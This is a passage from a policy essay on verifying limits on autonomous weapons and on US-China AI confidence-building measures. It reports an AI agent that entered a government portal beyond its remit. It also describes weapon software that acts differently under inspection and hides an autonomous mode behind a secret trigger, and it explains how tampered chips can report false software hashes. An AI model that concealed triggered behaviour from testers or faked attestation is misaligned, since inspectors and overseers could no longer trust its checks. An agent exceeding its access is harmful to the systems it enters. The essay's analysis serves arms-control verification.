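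A recorder with an open design, which Gubrud and Altmann call a "glass box", would store each hash with the time of the command. Inspectors would collect the entries on periodic visits. If somebody later questioned an attack, the state would produce the full record and the inspectors would compute its hash. A match with the stored hash would show that nobody had edited the record since the box made the entry.

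The weapon would carry a second glass box, which would receive the console's entry by radio and record when the weapon fired. If a drone sank a fishing boat at 14:03:20 and the entry showed a command at 14:03:12, the drone had been in contact with that console and the command came before the attack. If the drone had no entry, no registered console was used to order the attack. That would fit a government's claim that the drone malfunctioned, but it would fit equally well if the government had deliberately let the drone choose its own targets.

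The main weakness is that a hash seals false records as well as true ones. A state could feed invented pictures and an automatic command into the console, and the resulting record would pass every later check. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is hard to prove that a particular person gave a command. The second box is also of little use on the many drones that now explode on their targets, because it is destroyed with the drone.

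They say that anyone who stole the inspectors' database would get only "strings of gibberish". This is true of the hashes, but each entry also includes a time, so the thief would learn how often the state had attacked and when.

Gubrud and Altmann argue in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that records of this kind, together with routine inspections and ordinary intelligence, would deter cheating, because the military benefits of a secret autonomous weapon were "uncertain and hypothetical". The war in Ukraine has made those benefits much less hypothetical. They also expected a state to need extensive trials, which would be hard to conceal. Ukraine did detect Russia's trials over Zaporizhzhia, but only from the wreckage.

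### Supervised tests and the program that comes later

A government could invite its rivals to a demonstration that its drones ignore fishing boats. Nuclear arms control has a precedent from 1988, when American and Soviet scientists each measured an underground nuclear explosion at the other side's test site to compare methods of checking a limit on the size of tests. But instruments can measure the size of an explosion, which does not depend on whether anyone is watching, while a drone's software could be written to behave differently during a demonstration.

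Software can behave differently during a test than in use. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*, a summary of Fujimoto and Benz's paper, compares this to malware that stays inactive until it has left the security researchers' test computer. A weapon might have an autonomous mode that starts only when it receives a specific 64-digit binary code. Testers who tried a billion codes a second would need almost 600 years to try them all. They might find the mode by reading the program, but not if a neural network had learned to respond to some signal in its camera images, because researchers cannot yet reliably find such triggers inside a network.

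Fujimoto and Benz want states to agree on which code, training data, logs and model weights (the numbers a network has learned) they will share, with privacy protections so that no state has to hand over everything. An enemy could use shared weights, like shared source code, to work out how to fool the weapon.

Even a thorough test applies only to the version of the software that inspectors saw. They could take a hash of that version and later compare it with a hash of the software on the drone, but the drone's own computer would normally calculate the second hash. If the owner had altered the computer, it could report the first hash again. To prevent this, some phones and games consoles use a protected chip that checks the software before it runs and signs the result with a secret key. Owners of such devices have often found ways round the chip, and an army would have far more money and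 time to do so.

Legitimate updates make verification harder. A new hash would show that the software had changed, but not whether the change improved a map or let the drone attack without human approval. If an air force updated its drones every week and each inspection took a month, the drones would almost always be running software that nobody had checked. Less frequent updates would solve this, but in wartime the enemy's jamming changes too fast for a military to wait.

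### Monitoring computing power

The most ambitious proposals concern the data centres where developers train AI. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a certain size. Laboratories and cloud companies would have to keep tamper-evident records of how they used their chips. A joint technical body would compare these records with lists of chips and request access if something looked wrong.

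Daley, the chief AI officer of a Canadian university, presents this as a way to provide warning. Both states could keep developing AI, but neither would be taken by surprise. He concedes that a state would have no reason to join if it expected a lasting advantage from being first. The warning would also have to arrive before training ended, because after that the state could copy the model and store the copies anywhere.

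Large training runs are fairly easy to spot, unless developers learn to spread them out or use less computing power. But the size of a run is an imperfect guide to what the model can do, because developers can make some models more capable without more training by running them longer on each problem.

The main difficulty with drones is that their programs are so small. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. An image-recognition program for a drone might use 10 billion operations to process a picture, and about three times as many to learn from it. Training it on a million pictures, 100 times each, would take 3 × 10^18 operations, about one 33-millionth of the threshold. A single data-centre chip doing 100 trillion operations a second would finish in just over eight hours. A threshold low enough to catch this would also cover a great deal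 of ordinary work in universities and small companies.

Monitoring large training runs might still give warning of other military software. Fujimoto and Benz describe an American plan to connect all the armed forces, in which AI would sort incoming information for commanders. Part of the plan covers nuclear command and communications, and they expect defence companies to use the largest commercial models for such work. They propose tracking how much computing each country devotes to military AI, much as inspectors track nuclear material. However, the use of chips is harder to track than that of uranium in a power station, because the same chip can forecast the weather one day and train military AI the next.

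### When better monitoring is better spying

States may be less willing to admit inspectors who have more powerful tools. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, Vaynman (2021) argued that this willingness depends on what she calls demonstrable control, the inspected state's ability to limit what a tool collects and to see that the limit holds. A fixed camera with a known resolution gives the state more of this control than a human inspector, who can look around and whose memory nobody can check.

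AI is poorly suited to inspections because the inspected state could not be sure what a rival's software might infer from a few permitted pictures. The rival could explain how its software works, but that would reveal its own secrets, and its engineers may not fully understand the software. Inspection drones raise a similar problem because they can easily change course. Even the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed crewed flights with agreed cameras on known routes, drew complaints that Russia was using it to study American infrastructure. The United States left the treaty in 2020.

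AI can also help states cheat. In one experiment Vaynman cites, stickers on a street sign made software mistake it for a different sign, and a researcher suggested that the same method could make a tank look like a delivery truck. A state might also submit fake images with its official declarations. Analysts could probably detect them, but checking would take time and money.

Vaynman is more hopeful about small commercial satellites. They reveal nothing that a rival could not buy, and a government can publish their pictures when it accuses somebody of cheating. The satellites can help count large drones but cannot check their software. For intrusive inspections, she suggests that rivals build the AI tools together from the start so that both know what the tools can do. No treaty had yet used the tools she discusses, so her forecasts rest on analogy with older inspections.

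Daley takes the argument further and describes a loop. A state that fears spying restricts what inspectors see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement then use that doubt to demand stricter checks. Stricter checks need more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better software speeds up the loop because it helps inspectors both detect cheating and learn things they were not supposed to.

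Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means designing a check so that the evidence of compliance comes out separately from everything else. Even narrow questions can reveal too much if they are repeated. An inspector who could ask only whether a state had used more than a certain amount of computing could pick out one value from a million possibilities with 20 yes-or-no answers, by choosing amounts that halve the remaining possibilities each time. Daley therefore wants designers to measure what repeated questions reveal, and what somebody could learn by combining the answers with satellite pictures or job advertisements. He cites tests of "minimal disclosure", which measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but cautions that they do not show the method would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state.

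Daley offers no estimate of how strong the loop is, and it does not have to end in failure. The factory sensor in the INF Treaty, for example, reduced the spying risk and helped make an agreement possible. Daley would like scientists from rival countries to begin joint tests before their governments take fixed positions. A group of experts did this for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades, and drone software can change in a week.

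### Agreements about behaviour

Confidence-building measures avoid this problem because they do not require anyone to open a weapon for inspection. The best-known example is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. Their warships had harassed each other throughout the 1960s, and in May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. The agreement required captains to keep clear of each other's formations, signal their movements and stop practising attacks on each other's ships. Officers from the two navies met every year to go through complaints in private.

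In 1985 the American navy secretary, John Lehman, said incidents were far less common than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Better relations in the early 1970s could explain some of the initial fall, but by 1985 relations had been bad for years. The agreement did not stop deliberate clashes. In February 1988 Soviet ships purposely bumped two American warships sailing through Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea.

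Horowitz and Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in 2021. Its main purpose would be to reduce accidental escalation and doubt about whether anyone intended a machine's actions. For example, it could require drones to stay a kilometre from crewed ships. A captain could see whether a drone complied without knowing anything about its code. Machines might be easier to regulate than sailors in one respect, because a navy could program the rule into every drone at once, whereas sailors might ignore it out of bravado. A rule that drones must display a light when flying without a pilot would be much weaker, because outsiders could not tell whether the light was accurate.

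The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. They promise to review weapons for legality, test them throughout their life cycles, train users to understand the weapons' limits, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. The declaration is not binding, and neither Russia nor China joined. An early version called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the final text left that out.

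In Peru in November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed the need for humans to control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Under their statement, a country could still let software identify launches, rank targets and recommend a response, and say that a person had made the decision. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) therefore overstates the statement by describing it as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Both governments probably found the statement easy to make because they wanted to keep human control anyway.

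Unofficial talks have gone into more detail. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have brought together American and Chinese experts on AI and security since 2019. Participants have discussed placing some targets off limits to AI-enabled weapons, and the two institutions have produced a shared glossary of AI terms. Shared definitions are useful because two governments that define "autonomous" differently could each believe the other had broken a promise.

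### The American-Chinese incident channel

The American and Chinese governments first discussed an emergency channel for AI in 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times, American officials came to talks in Switzerland the next year hoping to discuss runaway AI, but the Chinese side treated this as a theoretical worry and turned the discussion to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thought the Chinese naturally saw any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". The Trump administration showed little interest until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model, which was unusually good at breaking into computer systems, alarmed both governments.

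The United States and China held a first dialogue on AI that September as part of trade talks, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. After Xi's visit to Washington later in the month, they announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. In the official statements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House referred to "SI incidents" (for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term) and the Chinese government referred to "AI incidents", but neither defined an incident.

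Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the channel to cover cases such as an AI agent breaking into foreign computers or accidentally shutting down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. A government cannot warn a rival about an incident it has not heard of, and even the company responsible may not notice it quickly. OpenAI took about two months to discover that its agent had entered the Australian government portal.

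Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

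Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions and AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also reports the account from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, which said only that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control. *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, citing Reuters, reports that Trump told NBC both leaders thought some minimal safeguards would be good, but that they "did not get into definitions". Without a definition, it is unclear whether a swarm defending a fleet by itself would count as a major military action.

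Neither government has publicly confirmed that the channel is working. Chris McGuire, a former American official quoted by VOA, thought the September results might be close to the most the relationship would allow, but he saw some value in the talks as a confidence-building measure.

### Whether these measures need trust

Sceptics object that confidence-building measures need trust to work but cannot create it. A government that suspects its rival of planning an attack will not believe a telephone call denying it, and one that trusts its rival hardly needs the call. The Peru statement is open to this criticism because neither country can see how the other makes nuclear decisions.

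Defenders reply that these measures are meant to keep governments from misreading each other, not to stop cheating. Two governments that distrust each other completely can still both want to avoid a war over a faulty drone. The Incidents at Sea Agreement worked between enemies because each captain could see what the other ship was doing and respond in kind, without relying on the other navy's assurances.

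A call can help in a similar way if it includes something an attacker would not want to reveal. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that an approaching drone is part of an attack. If the owner calls and says only that the drone is lost, that estimate should not change, because an attacker would say the same. The owner could instead give the drone's exact position and invite the other side to shoot it down. If 90% of honest owners would do this but only 10% of attackers would, the chance of an attack falls to about 3%. However, the owner can make this offer only if it knows where the drone is, and it may not know if it has lost contact with the drone.

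A telephone link between governments also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China refused the call, saying that the United States had not created the right atmosphere.
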